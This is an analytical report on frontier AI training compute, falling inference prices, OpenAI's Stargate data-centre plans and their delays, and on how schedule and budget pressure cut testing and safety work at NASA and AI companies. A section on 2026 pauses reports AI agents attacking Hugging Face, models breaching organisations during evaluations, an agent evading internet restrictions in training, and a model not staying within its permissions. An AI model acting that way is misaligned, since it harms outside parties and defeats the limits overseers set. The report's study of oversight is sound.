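Training compute does not rise with every model. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, though this is an estimate because OpenAI does not publish the figures. According to Transformer, the earlier pattern would have required around 10^27 operations for GPT-5's pre-training. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the example above would have needed 289 days to perform them.

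OpenAI could use less training compute because, from about September 2024, developers learned to use post-training compute much more productively by training models to reason through a problem before answering. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, GPT-4.5 might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training would reach the same performance at about a ninth of the total cost. The saving varies by benchmark, and Epoch AI estimated it from limited data.

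According to Epoch AI, OpenAI applied its new methods to a smaller model instead of a very large one because it lacked suitable training data and the time and compute for the necessary experiments, while competitors were gaining customers. By this account, a fixed budget shaped GPT-5 when OpenAI chose the design. The smaller model still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding. Better methods can replace compute, so a model trained with less of it is not necessarily a reduced model, as a weapon built with a tenth of the planned materials almost certainly would be a reduced weapon.

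GPT-5 was not necessarily cheaper to develop. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projections, that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Most of that money pays for experiments and other models, and even a half-billion-dollar final run would be a tenth of the 2024 figure. Comparing final runs alone would miss most of the cost, just as the construction price of a Zumwalt destroyer excludes its development cost.

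Epoch AI also expected the reduction to be temporary. Post-training was cheap to expand while it was a tiny part of the total cost, but by one estimate it was growing tenfold every four months. Starting from $2 million, it would match $20 million of pre-training after four months and be ten times as large after eight. Expanding it further would then cost nearly as much as expanding the whole run. Epoch AI thought that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

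### The falling price of a given capability

While the best models become more expensive, matching an earlier model's performance becomes much cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. They multiplied the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that each model read and wrote during a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time. They then estimated how the price changed between April 2024 and November 2025 among models with similar scores.

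The estimate covers the price that customers pay to run a model and does not directly measure the cost of training one. It also covers only the models with the best combinations of price and score. Among all models, the price fell almost half as fast. The rate also varied with difficulty. On a set of advanced science questions, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores and only 1.7 for the lowest. The result for the software benchmark is less certain because it had only 21 observations. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, and the rest to better hardware and competition.

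In the same period, the price of running the newest frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and wrote much more text while reasoning. This matters for a customer with a fixed budget, because when Gundlach and colleagues held the price of the test constant, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software, possibly because better post-training had improved those scores without making the models more expensive to run.

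Researchers disagree about how long high running costs will last. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, argues that the new training methods mostly improve results when models write longer answers, which the developer has to pay for every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees with much of this but argues that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast and that Ord's data on the training methods are limited.

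Falling prices also make delay more expensive for a developer. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the market price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 to 5 in eight months, roughly the length of Orion's delay. A model that would have been good value on time can then be too expensive to sell, even if it works as planned. The customer loses less, because someone else may soon offer the same capability for less. A developer that misses a dated capability target may likewise reach it later with a cheaper model, whereas waiting never restored the 20 kilowatts of power that NASA cut from Freedom's experiments.

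## Data centre plans and their revisions

Data centres are easier to compare with weapon and space programmes than AI models are, because companies announce what they will build, by when and at what cost. The best-known plan is Stargate, a set of computing sites for OpenAI, mostly in the United States. Companies state the size of these sites in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. One gigawatt would supply around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

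### What Stargate promised

OpenAI and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate on 21 January 2025. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years, $100 billion of it immediately. SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations. The announcement did not include a capacity figure, but in July 2025 OpenAI described the January commitment as $500 billion for 10 GW over four years.

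The test for meeting that commitment then became easier. In September OpenAI (2025) spoke of "securing" the full amount by the end of the year. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) said the company had passed 10 GW, three years before its target date of 2029. That total consisted of signed contracts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). Three of the 10 GW came from contracts of the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Bloomberg also noted that Stargate had become a catchall name for OpenAI's data centre plans. In the same month, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) put the working capacity of Abilene, in Texas, the only Stargate site then in use, at about 0.3 GW.

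The original budget may have been large enough. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a data centre typically cost $44 billion per gigawatt used by its computers, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that price 10 GW would cost $440 billion, or closer to $300 billion if the 10 GW also included power for cooling and other overheads. Neither figure includes operating costs.

### Planned, operating and abandoned sites

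The capacities of the American sites below come mainly from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a review of satellite images and permits from April. Later reports update some of the entries.

| Site | Planned GW | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Six of eight buildings in use by September 2026, the last two due around November |
| Abilene expansion | 0.9 | OpenAI withdrew in March 2026 and Microsoft took the site |
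| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Under construction, first building due in late 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Under construction in April 2026, first building due by October |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Buildings under construction, power plant without an air permit |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Foundations under way in early 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundations under way in early 2026 |
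| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Land cleared, no large building visible in early 2026 |
| SB Energy campus, Ohio | 10 | OpenAI signed a lease in August 2026, first 0.8 GW expected in 2028 |
| Georgia | Not stated | Delayed in August 2026 |
| Britain | Not stated | Paused because of high energy costs |
| Norway | Not stated | Dropped |

Skibell (2026), in *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*, reported that the Georgia project, a $20 billion data centre near the coast, had problems with the local utility. The 2028 date for the Ohio campus is less certain than the other dates because it comes from a market commentary on a reposting site, Freedom Bunker's *Musk Says “SoftBank Is Defaulting On Turbine Orders”* (2026).

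A data centre's capacity can seem to shrink when the plan hasn't changed, because some figures cover total power, including cooling, and others cover only the computers. Most figures in the table are for total power. At Abilene, the computers use 0.82 GW of the 1.2 GW total. The developer at Shackelford gives 1.4 GW for the computers alone, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW in total. Anyone who took both Shackelford figures as total power would wrongly report a 30 percent cut.

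### Abilene

Abilene is the best site for comparing promised dates with actual ones because it is the only site that has been running for long. Crusoe is building eight similar buildings there, each of about 0.1 GW, so OpenAI could use the first while Crusoe built the rest. The promised dates below come from Crusoe (2025) unless the table gives another source. The actual dates are mostly estimates from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which dates each building from satellite images, permits and company statements.

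| Milestone | Promised or forecast | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings 1 and 2 | Power by mid-2025 | Operating by late September and late December 2025 |
| Buildings 3 and 4 | March 2026, in building permits | Late May 2026 or after |
| All eight buildings | Mid-2026 | Around November 2026 |
| 1 GW of total power | July 2026, forecast by Epoch AI in November 2025 | Around November 2026 |

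Crusoe announced the start of work on the last six buildings in March 2025, and its plan allowed about 15 months for them. Finishing in November 2026 would mean the work took 20 months, a third longer than planned. That overrun is close to the median delay of American weapon programmes approved before the 2010s, though one site is weak evidence about data centres in general.

These dates could be wrong by some months. Epoch AI warns that some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when its computers are in use. Crusoe had promised power for the first two buildings, and Oracle, the cloud company that owns the chips at Abilene, began delivering the chips in June 2025. Crusoe may therefore have met its date for building 1, which Epoch AI counts as fully operational only from late September. Epoch AI counted four buildings as operating in its review of 17 April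 2026, but reduced the number to two five days later, after a post by Oracle. It dated the last two buildings by assuming that they took as long to finish as building 3. Later in November, Oracle still called the campus "nearly complete", according to UA.News' *Oracle says OpenAI contract is fully funded*.

OpenAI planned to expand the Abilene site from 1.2 GW to about 2.1 GW but dropped the plan in March 2026. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* summarises a Bloomberg report that gave several reasons, including financing, slow power supply and changes in OpenAI's demand forecasts. Winter weather had also shut down part of the site's cooling for days and strained relations between OpenAI and Crusoe. OpenAI may have wanted newer chips than Abilene was due to receive. Sachin Katti of OpenAI said only that the company had chosen to put the capacity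 elsewhere. No source identifies the other locations, so outsiders cannot check this.

Later that month Crusoe (2026) announced a 0.9 GW campus for Microsoft on the adjacent land, with the first building due to have power in mid-2027. OpenAI's programme lost capacity at Abilene, but the site as a whole is still due to reach 2.1 GW.

### Paying for on-site power

Much of the difficulty at Abilene came from getting electricity. A new data centre can wait years for a grid connection, and in Northern Virginia the wait grew from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. OpenAI's partners therefore decided to build 6.8 GW of their own power generation. Crusoe used gas turbines derived from aircraft engines because manufacturers were quoting waits of up to seven years for the larger turbines used in ordinary power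 stations.

The strategy produced the first two buildings in about a year, the fastest time Cleanview had measured. It also cost more. Crusoe's chief executive put the company's cost at $19.2 billion a gigawatt including the gas plants, compared with the usual $9 billion to $11 billion for a data centre without chips. This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a site on the grid pays for power stations through its electricity bills.

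Amazon instead used grid power at its New Carlisle, Indiana, site for Anthropic, a rival developer. By Cleanview's analysis of satellite images, the site passed 1 GW in March 2026, two months later than Epoch AI had forecast but probably about eight months before Abilene. Cleanview sees this lead as evidence against on-site power, but Amazon may have found a place where the grid had power to spare.

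### From owning to renting

Stargate began as a company that would invest in its own infrastructure. By March 2026 OpenAI still owned no data centre outright and bought computing from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, according to a CNBC article cited in Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble*. In August OpenAI agreed to rent all of the 10 GW Ohio campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, according to Deutscher's (2026) *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

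Renting works much like a fixed-price contract for OpenAI. If the Ohio campus costs more to build than SB Energy expects, SB Energy bears the increase unless the lease lets it raise the rent. Lenders also have to trust that OpenAI will pay the rent, and because OpenAI is losing money, SB Energy needs a financially stronger party to guarantee the payments.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, proposed to guarantee up to $250 billion of financing for the Ohio project, meaning it would cover payments that others failed to make. In August it reduced the proposal to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio (2026), *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. An analyst quoted in the article thought the original sum had made Nvidia's investors nervous. The smaller guarantee would cover only the first phase of about 5 GW, half of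 what Nvidia had planned to back. The amount per gigawatt has hardly changed, from $25 billion to roughly $24 billion at most. The parties will consider financing for the second phase later, so it depends on how the first one goes and on whether lenders still want to fund data centres by then.

### OpenAI's stated spending

News reports have described OpenAI's changes to its spending plans as both a dramatic cut and a sharp increase. The figures cover different years and kinds of spending.

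| Date | Amount ($ billion) | Period | Described as |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About 1,400 | Eight years | Commitments |
| February 2026 | About 600 | To 2030 | Compute |
| July 2026 | 750 | To 2030 | Compute |
| July 2026, reported in September | About 856 | 2026–2030 | Compute and infrastructure |

Tangermann called the change from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion a cut of more than half and described both sums as spending before the end of the decade. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spread the larger figure over eight years when he gave it in November 2025. If OpenAI had planned to spend the same amount each year, the first five years would have taken $875 billion, and the February target of $600 billion would be a cut of about 30 percent. If it had planned to increase spending by 30 percent a year, the first five years would have taken only about $530 billion, and the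 February target would not be a cut. OpenAI has not published the yearly figures that would show the size of any cut, and contracts already signed are also not the same as a spending target.

The rise from $600 billion to $750 billion, or 25 percent, is the most reliable change, because *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) gives both figures as spending on compute by 2030. The $856 billion figure comes from a private presentation that the *Financial Times* obtained. It is 43 percent above the February target of $600 billion, but Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that it may include infrastructure that the earlier figure left out. The $750 billion figure also dates from July, so some of the gap of about $106 billion between the two July figures probably comes from a difference in definition.

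OpenAI never said how much compute the $600 billion would buy, so an outsider cannot tell whether the increases come from cost growth or from a plan to buy more compute.

Between May and July, OpenAI's forecast of the cash it would use up from 2026 to 2030 fell from about $305 billion to $278 billion, even as planned spending rose. Stan attributes the fall to partners paying for much of the construction. The forecast also relies on revenue growing from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. On 1 December, *The Information* reported that OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). That report gave no new total for compute.

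### The large cloud companies

While OpenAI was revising its plans, the largest cloud companies were raising theirs. After the first-quarter results of 2026, the *Financial Times* put the combined capital spending planned by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for the year at about $725 billion, 77 percent more than in 2025. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to *Fortune*. These companies pay mostly from their existing businesses, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in June that the combined capital spending of the four and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to cover the difference.

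Higher spending plans do not show that the data centres are on time. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because companies building data centres for it were late, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД*, a Russian summary of a Business Insider article. In a table of annual spending, this delay would look like a saving.

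### Late openings across the industry

Analysts have estimated delays at many sites, mostly by using permits and satellite images. The energy research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 American projects due in 2026, totalling 16 GW, and expected delays or worse at 30 to 50 percent of them, as Hiar reported in February in *Data center construction delays grow* (2026). Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) gives a similar range. SynMax, a satellite analysis company, estimated that about 40 percent of sites due in 2026 would be more than three months late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that the companies involved denied this.

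Sightline's range may be too low. Only about 5 of the 16 GW were under construction early in the year. TMIA, which published figures from the same series, says building typically takes 12 to 18 months. If that held, almost none of the remaining 11 GW, or 69 percent of the total, could open in 2026. Some of that capacity probably never got past an announcement.

All of these are forecasts. The closest thing to a result is TMIA's figure for 2025, when 26 percent of the capacity due was delayed. The figure does not show how long the delays were, so it cannot be compared with the median delays of weapon programmes. There is no equivalent figure for cost because the companies do not publish an approved estimate for each site, so outsiders cannot check whether data centres keep to their budgets as well as other modular projects do.

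### Which limit binds

Through most of 2026, the scarcest resources were electricity and the equipment and permits needed to supply it. At the New Mexico site, Oracle's partners kept putting up buildings while the company responsible for the power plant gave up its right to a permit decision by 23 November, because it risked a refusal. Ashraf says in *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay* that the hearing is in December. A New Jersey site meant to serve Microsoft was delayed by trouble getting generator permits, then again when its developer switched to fuel cells. Satellite images from October showed no backup generators or cooling equipment at a Texas site. Reports on these delayed sites do not mention a shortage of AI chips.

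A lack of finance did not stop construction in that period. Epoch AI concluded in August, from a study of Anthropic, that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, and in November Oracle said its building work for OpenAI was fully funded after it had raised $20 billion. But finance limits how much companies can plan for later years, as Nvidia's smaller guarantee shows. OpenAI is now seeking $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first aiming for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, denied that the company had lowered its ambitions, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*.

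Permission to build could become the tighter limit on data centre plans. After the American elections of November 2026, Cleanview counted nine states whose governor or governor-elect had imposed or promised a pause on new data centres. Those states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity, 41 percent of the national total, according to Freedom Bunker's *Microsoft Pulls The Plug On Oracle AI Rental* (2026). Campaign promises may not be kept, and a pause on new projects might not affect sites already under construction. OpenAI has nonetheless discussed lowering its expectations for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

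Most of the capacity that OpenAI has failed to get on time is delayed rather than cancelled. The only site it is known to have abandoned is the one in Norway, and another customer took over the Abilene expansion. Its total of signed contracts grew throughout. However, companies publicise new sites more than cancelled ones, and Sightline counted delays and cancellations together, so the industry may have dropped more capacity than the OpenAI cases suggest.

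A late data centre can also end up better than the one its sponsors planned, because the chips are installed last and can be newer. Epoch AI measures compute in units of one Nvidia H100, an older AI chip. It expects Shackelford to have 3.6 million units on 1.4 GW of computer power, compared with 1.0 million on 0.82 GW at Abilene, or about twice as much compute per gigawatt. The developer still lacks that compute during the delay, when its competitors may already have theirs.

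## What happens to testing and safety work when money or time runs short

A team that has to deliver a spacecraft or an AI model by a fixed date can catch up by checking it less, whereas the owner of a late data centre usually still builds all of it. NASA dropped some tests from Space Station Freedom and the Webb telescope to save money, but Freedom never flew and Webb worked, so neither shows the harm a missing test can do. Official inquiries into NASA's failures at Mars in 1999 and on the shuttle Columbia in 2003 provide better evidence.

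### Why testing is easy to cut

When the delivery date is fixed, delays in earlier work shorten testing because testing comes last. Suppose a project has 18 months for building and six for testing. If building takes 20 percent longer than planned, it uses up 3.6 months of the testing time, or 60 percent.

A skipped test leaves no visible gap in the product. Suppose a $5 million test would catch a flaw that has a 5 percent chance of destroying a $200 million spacecraft. The test prevents an expected loss of $10 million, twice its price. But a manager who skips it saves $5 million for certain and has a 95 percent chance of avoiding the loss anyway.

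Margins and safety staff are easy to cut because their value is hard to see. A margin is spare weight, power, time or money kept for surprises, and it looks like waste until managers need it. Safety engineers check other people's work and produce nothing that the customer receives. Tests are also easier to cut than instruments, because a scientist will complain if NASA drops their instrument, and no one has the same stake in a test.

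### The Mars losses of 1999

In the 1990s NASA tried to fly more robotic missions for less money, under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". In late 1999 it lost four spacecraft at Mars: Mars Climate Orbiter in September, and Mars Polar Lander and two small probes called Deep Space 2 in December. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA centre, managed all of them, and Lockheed Martin built the orbiter and the lander.

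The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), which NASA appointed to review the 1999 losses of Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander, compared them with successful missions. The orbiter and lander formed a single project, Mars '98. The launch window, which opens for about a month every 26 months, fixed the project's schedule, and the choice of rocket fixed its weight. NASA had also fixed the scientific instruments and the cost, so managers could vary only margins and risk.

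| Mission | Development cost ($ million, 1999 prices) | What it bought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | About 250, including the value of reused equipment | One orbiter | Success |
| Mars Pathfinder | About 200 | One lander and a small rover | Success |
| Mars '98 | About 190 | One orbiter and one lander, with about three times Pathfinder's science | Both lost |

The team concluded that NASA had underfunded Mars '98 by at least 30 percent, partly because Lockheed Martin had made an aggressive proposal. The shortfall was $57 million if the project needed 30 percent more than it got, or $81 million if it got 30 percent less than it needed. Both sums are much smaller than the $290 million that Science News' *Reviewers see red over recent Mars programs* gives as the cost of the two spacecraft.

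The Mars Climate Orbiter flew into the Martian atmosphere because Lockheed Martin had supplied navigation data in English instead of metric units. Better checks could have caught the mistake, but software testing was inadequate and the navigation team was too small and poorly trained. The team noticed odd readings during the flight but didn't find their cause.

The lander probably crashed because its engines shut down too early. When its legs unfolded during the descent, sensors could send a brief false signal that it had touched down, and the software did not discard such signals. Engineers had tested the whole system on the ground, but the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly, so the false signals did not show up. They did not repeat the test with the correct wiring.

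Nobody can be certain of this cause, because the lander sent no data during its descent. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the project had left out descent data under a rule against spending on work that did not directly help the lander to land safely. The investigators thought this was defensible for the project but not for the wider Mars programme, since engineers designing the next lander needed to know what had happened to this one.

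Between the loss of the orbiter and the loss of the lander, more than 50 JPL experts examined how the lander might fail. They listed a false touchdown signal as a possibility, but Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its tests reassured them. They could not tell from the description that the test had missed this flaw.

The two probes are the clearest case of a deliberate cut. They were to hit the ground at about 200 metres a second, and the original plan included an impact test of a complete probe with its power on. Senior managers at JPL and NASA headquarters agreed to drop the test, citing cost, schedule and a better use for the test probe. JPL could not identify a probable cause for the loss of the probes, so it is not known whether the test would have prevented the loss.

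Some members of Congress doubted that money was the main problem. AIP's *House Science Committee Holds Hearing on Mars Missions* (2000) reports that at a House hearing in April 2000, Dana Rohrabacher called bigger budgets and more staff "an easy way out". The committee's chairman, James Sensenbrenner, thought effective management was the major issue. Management did fail. Mars '98 had an inexperienced project manager without enough senior support. JPL's managers believed that headquarters would allow no cost increase and did not press their concerns, and headquarters took this for agreement. But lack of money caused some of the management problems. Many key technical areas had only one engineer, and much of Lockheed Martin's development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods.

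Ed Weiler, NASA's head of space science, accepted that the agency had gone too far. "We found the boundary and we're stepping back from that boundary," he told reporters, according to CBS News. He also said NASA had lost only $500 million of the roughly $18 billion in hardware it had launched since 1992, Spaceflight Now reported. That total includes expensive missions, so it does not show whether cheap ones fail more often.

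The assessment team's comparison covers only six missions, and the team knew which had failed when it judged their margins. One of the six, Deep Space 1, is still a useful contrast because it also started with inadequate margins but did not depend on a planetary launch window. NASA reduced its performance requirements and delayed the launch by several months, and the mission succeeded.

### Columbia

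On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced the accident partly to a decade of tight budgets.

Between 1993 and 2002 the shuttle's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power, compared with 13 percent for NASA as a whole. One reason was that in 1994 the White House budget office began requiring NASA to cover cost overruns on the International Space Station from its human space flight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. NASA moved about $300 million from the shuttle to the station between fiscal years 1997 and 2000. The shuttle workforce fell by 42 percent from 1993 to 2002, from 30,091 people to 17,462.

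People disagreed at the time about whether these cuts affected safety. An outside review in 1994 found that NASA had made its early savings mostly through greater efficiency. In 1995 an advisory committee called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended reducing safety and quality staff "without reducing safety". José Garcia, a senior engineer at the launch site, wrote to President Clinton that NASA was removing the double checks that prevented catastrophic errors. Daniel Goldin, NASA's administrator, had already called the argument that budget cuts would harm shuttle safety "a bunch of crap". By 2000 NASA had decided that the staff cuts had gone too far and began hiring again.

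The board linked one of these savings directly to the accident. Cuts to NASA's budget and camera staff appeared to have weakened its ability to film launches. One tracking camera lost sight of Columbia, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the upper side of the wing. Engineers therefore could not see the damage, and managers declined to request pictures of the wing in orbit.

Tight money also led to schedule pressure. In 2001 a task force recommended saving money by limiting flights to the station to four a year. The resulting plan set the launch of Node 2, a connecting module, for 19 February 2004. The date was realistic at first, but delays used up the spare time, and by December 2002 managers were skipping or deferring tests they had previously required. One slide listed "Reduce testing scope" as one way to recover time. That slide was about Node 2, so it does not explain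 why the foam hit Columbia.

The schedule may still have influenced how managers treated the foam. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the fuel tank had hit another shuttle's booster rocket. For the first time, managers did not classify this kind of foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, the more serious category, and the next shuttle flew before they resolved the problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said only that the Node 2 date "may have begun to influence" such decisions. Its chairman, Harold Gehman, said every manager had denied there was schedule pressure, while the workers had reported a lot of it (Cowing 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*).

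The board thought managers had accepted many small risks without noticing how they added up, much as planners ignore delays that are each unlikely.

### OpenAI's superalignment pledge

Safety researchers at AI companies often need computing power as much as money. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

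OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but its leaders routinely refused the team's requests.

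The pledge was vague enough that OpenAI could have kept it while giving the team very little. It covered only compute secured by July 2023, and one source said nobody had told the team how OpenAI would spread it over the four years. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, used 100 units in the first year, and tripled its use each year after that, roughly the rate at which Epoch AI estimates its compute spending is growing. The pledged 20 units, spread evenly over four years, would be 5 percent of OpenAI's compute use in the first year, 1.7 percent in the second, 0.6 percent in the third and 0.2 percent in the fourth.

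OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. When US senators later asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, it replied that it had committed the 20 percent to AI safety over several years. OpenAI could count other teams' work under that wording, and it had also said in the original announcement that many teams would contribute.

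Leike blamed the company's priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The pressure therefore came mainly from competition for customers, which also made chips scarce inside the company. Internal politics probably made things worse. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and most of the sources said the team's access to chips declined after that, although one said it had been poor from the start.

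Resignations, like budget cuts, reduce safety work. By August 2024 nearly half of the people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI had left, according to a former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI has since given $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by Britain's AI Security Institute. That is less than 0.1 percent of the roughly $9 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025. OpenAI says independent researchers often find it difficult to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute.

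### Shorter tests and a weaker promise to pause

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that staff and outside testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's newest models, compared with months previously. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months of testing. Some testers of a later model, o3, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. This could be true, since automated tests can do in hours what takes a person weeks, but they mostly look for problems that someone has already thought of.

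Competition also explains a change at Anthropic, which had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its new policy of February 2026 dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would not make the world safer if less careful rivals carried on. The argument is reasonable, but it makes safeguards depend on how far ahead the company is. The change removed a condition for pausing that the company had agreed in advance, and that would have mattered most when stopping was expensive, though it did not cancel any test.

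### The pauses of 2026

Later in 2026 both companies stopped some of their work despite the competition.

| Date made public | Company | What it stopped | Preceding event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training aimed at deployment, for two weeks, while its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 31 August | Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training, the latter for several weeks | Its models breached three organisations during evaluations |
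| By 25 September | OpenAI | All other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent evaded internet restrictions during training |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short in internal tests |

Details of the August pauses come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For the third case, the Press Trust of India gave the cause shown in the table, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

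These decisions slowed the companies down while rivals could keep working. Two weeks is 14 percent of a 100-day training run. Anthropic also took about 150 engineers off other work to focus on security, reliability and privacy, although the last two serve customers as much as they reduce the dangers of advanced AI.

Three of the four decisions followed incidents, so they resemble NASA's response to its Mars losses more than a choice to protect testing beforehand. Some of the pauses also stopped evaluations, which was sensible because several of the incidents began in evaluations. Anthropic had set up some of its tests wrongly, much as Lockheed Martin had miswired the lander's sensors, but Anthropic's mistake exposed outsiders to harm.

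GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a company will put safety ahead of its schedule, because OpenAI found the problem before release. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. But customers would not want such a model either, and OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny by then, so its decision does not show what it would do about a less embarrassing fault.

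None of these pauses shows what happens when money runs short, because both companies were spending more on compute each year. The pressure the companies resisted came from schedules and competitors.

### What data would show that safety work goes first

Safety work can shrink without being singled out if the rest of the programme shrinks too. A fair way to check is to divide the percentage cut to safety work by the percentage cut to the whole programme. Suppose a developer plans to use 1,000 units of compute, including 100 for safety, but then has only 900. If safety gets 90, both cuts are 10 percent and the ratio is 1. If safety gets 60, its cut is 40 percent and the ratio is 4. A similar comparison is possible for the 1980s cuts to DARPA's parallel computing work, where the percentage cut to software and other supporting work was more than 20 times the percentage cut to prototype machines.

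Outsiders cannot make this calculation for an AI company. They would need the planned and actual compute and staff for safety work, the same figures for the whole company, and the dates of any changes. For testing, they would need a list of the tests planned before the model was finished, the days allotted to each, and a record of which tests managers shortened or dropped and why. Researchers could then check whether the cuts were larger when a rival had just released a model, as McNicol compared weapons approved when budgets were tight with those approved when budgets were larger.

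Time spent is an incomplete measure if automation has made testing faster. One check would be to plant known faults in a model and compare how many the old and new procedures find. JPL recommended something similar for spacecraft software after the lander's loss. If a one-week test found as many faults as a six-month one, including kinds the test's designers had not expected, OpenAI's reply would be convincing.

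Incident counts would be less useful, because a company that looks harder for incidents and reports them more openly will appear worse. The data would also have to include models that caused no trouble. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team examined successful missions alongside the failures, which most accident inquiries do not do, and learned more as a result.

Some information about cuts to testing and safety work may become available. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who saw only finished models would miss most of these cuts, so they would also need the test plans and quarterly compute budgets.

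## Whether the record of past programmes predicts frontier AI

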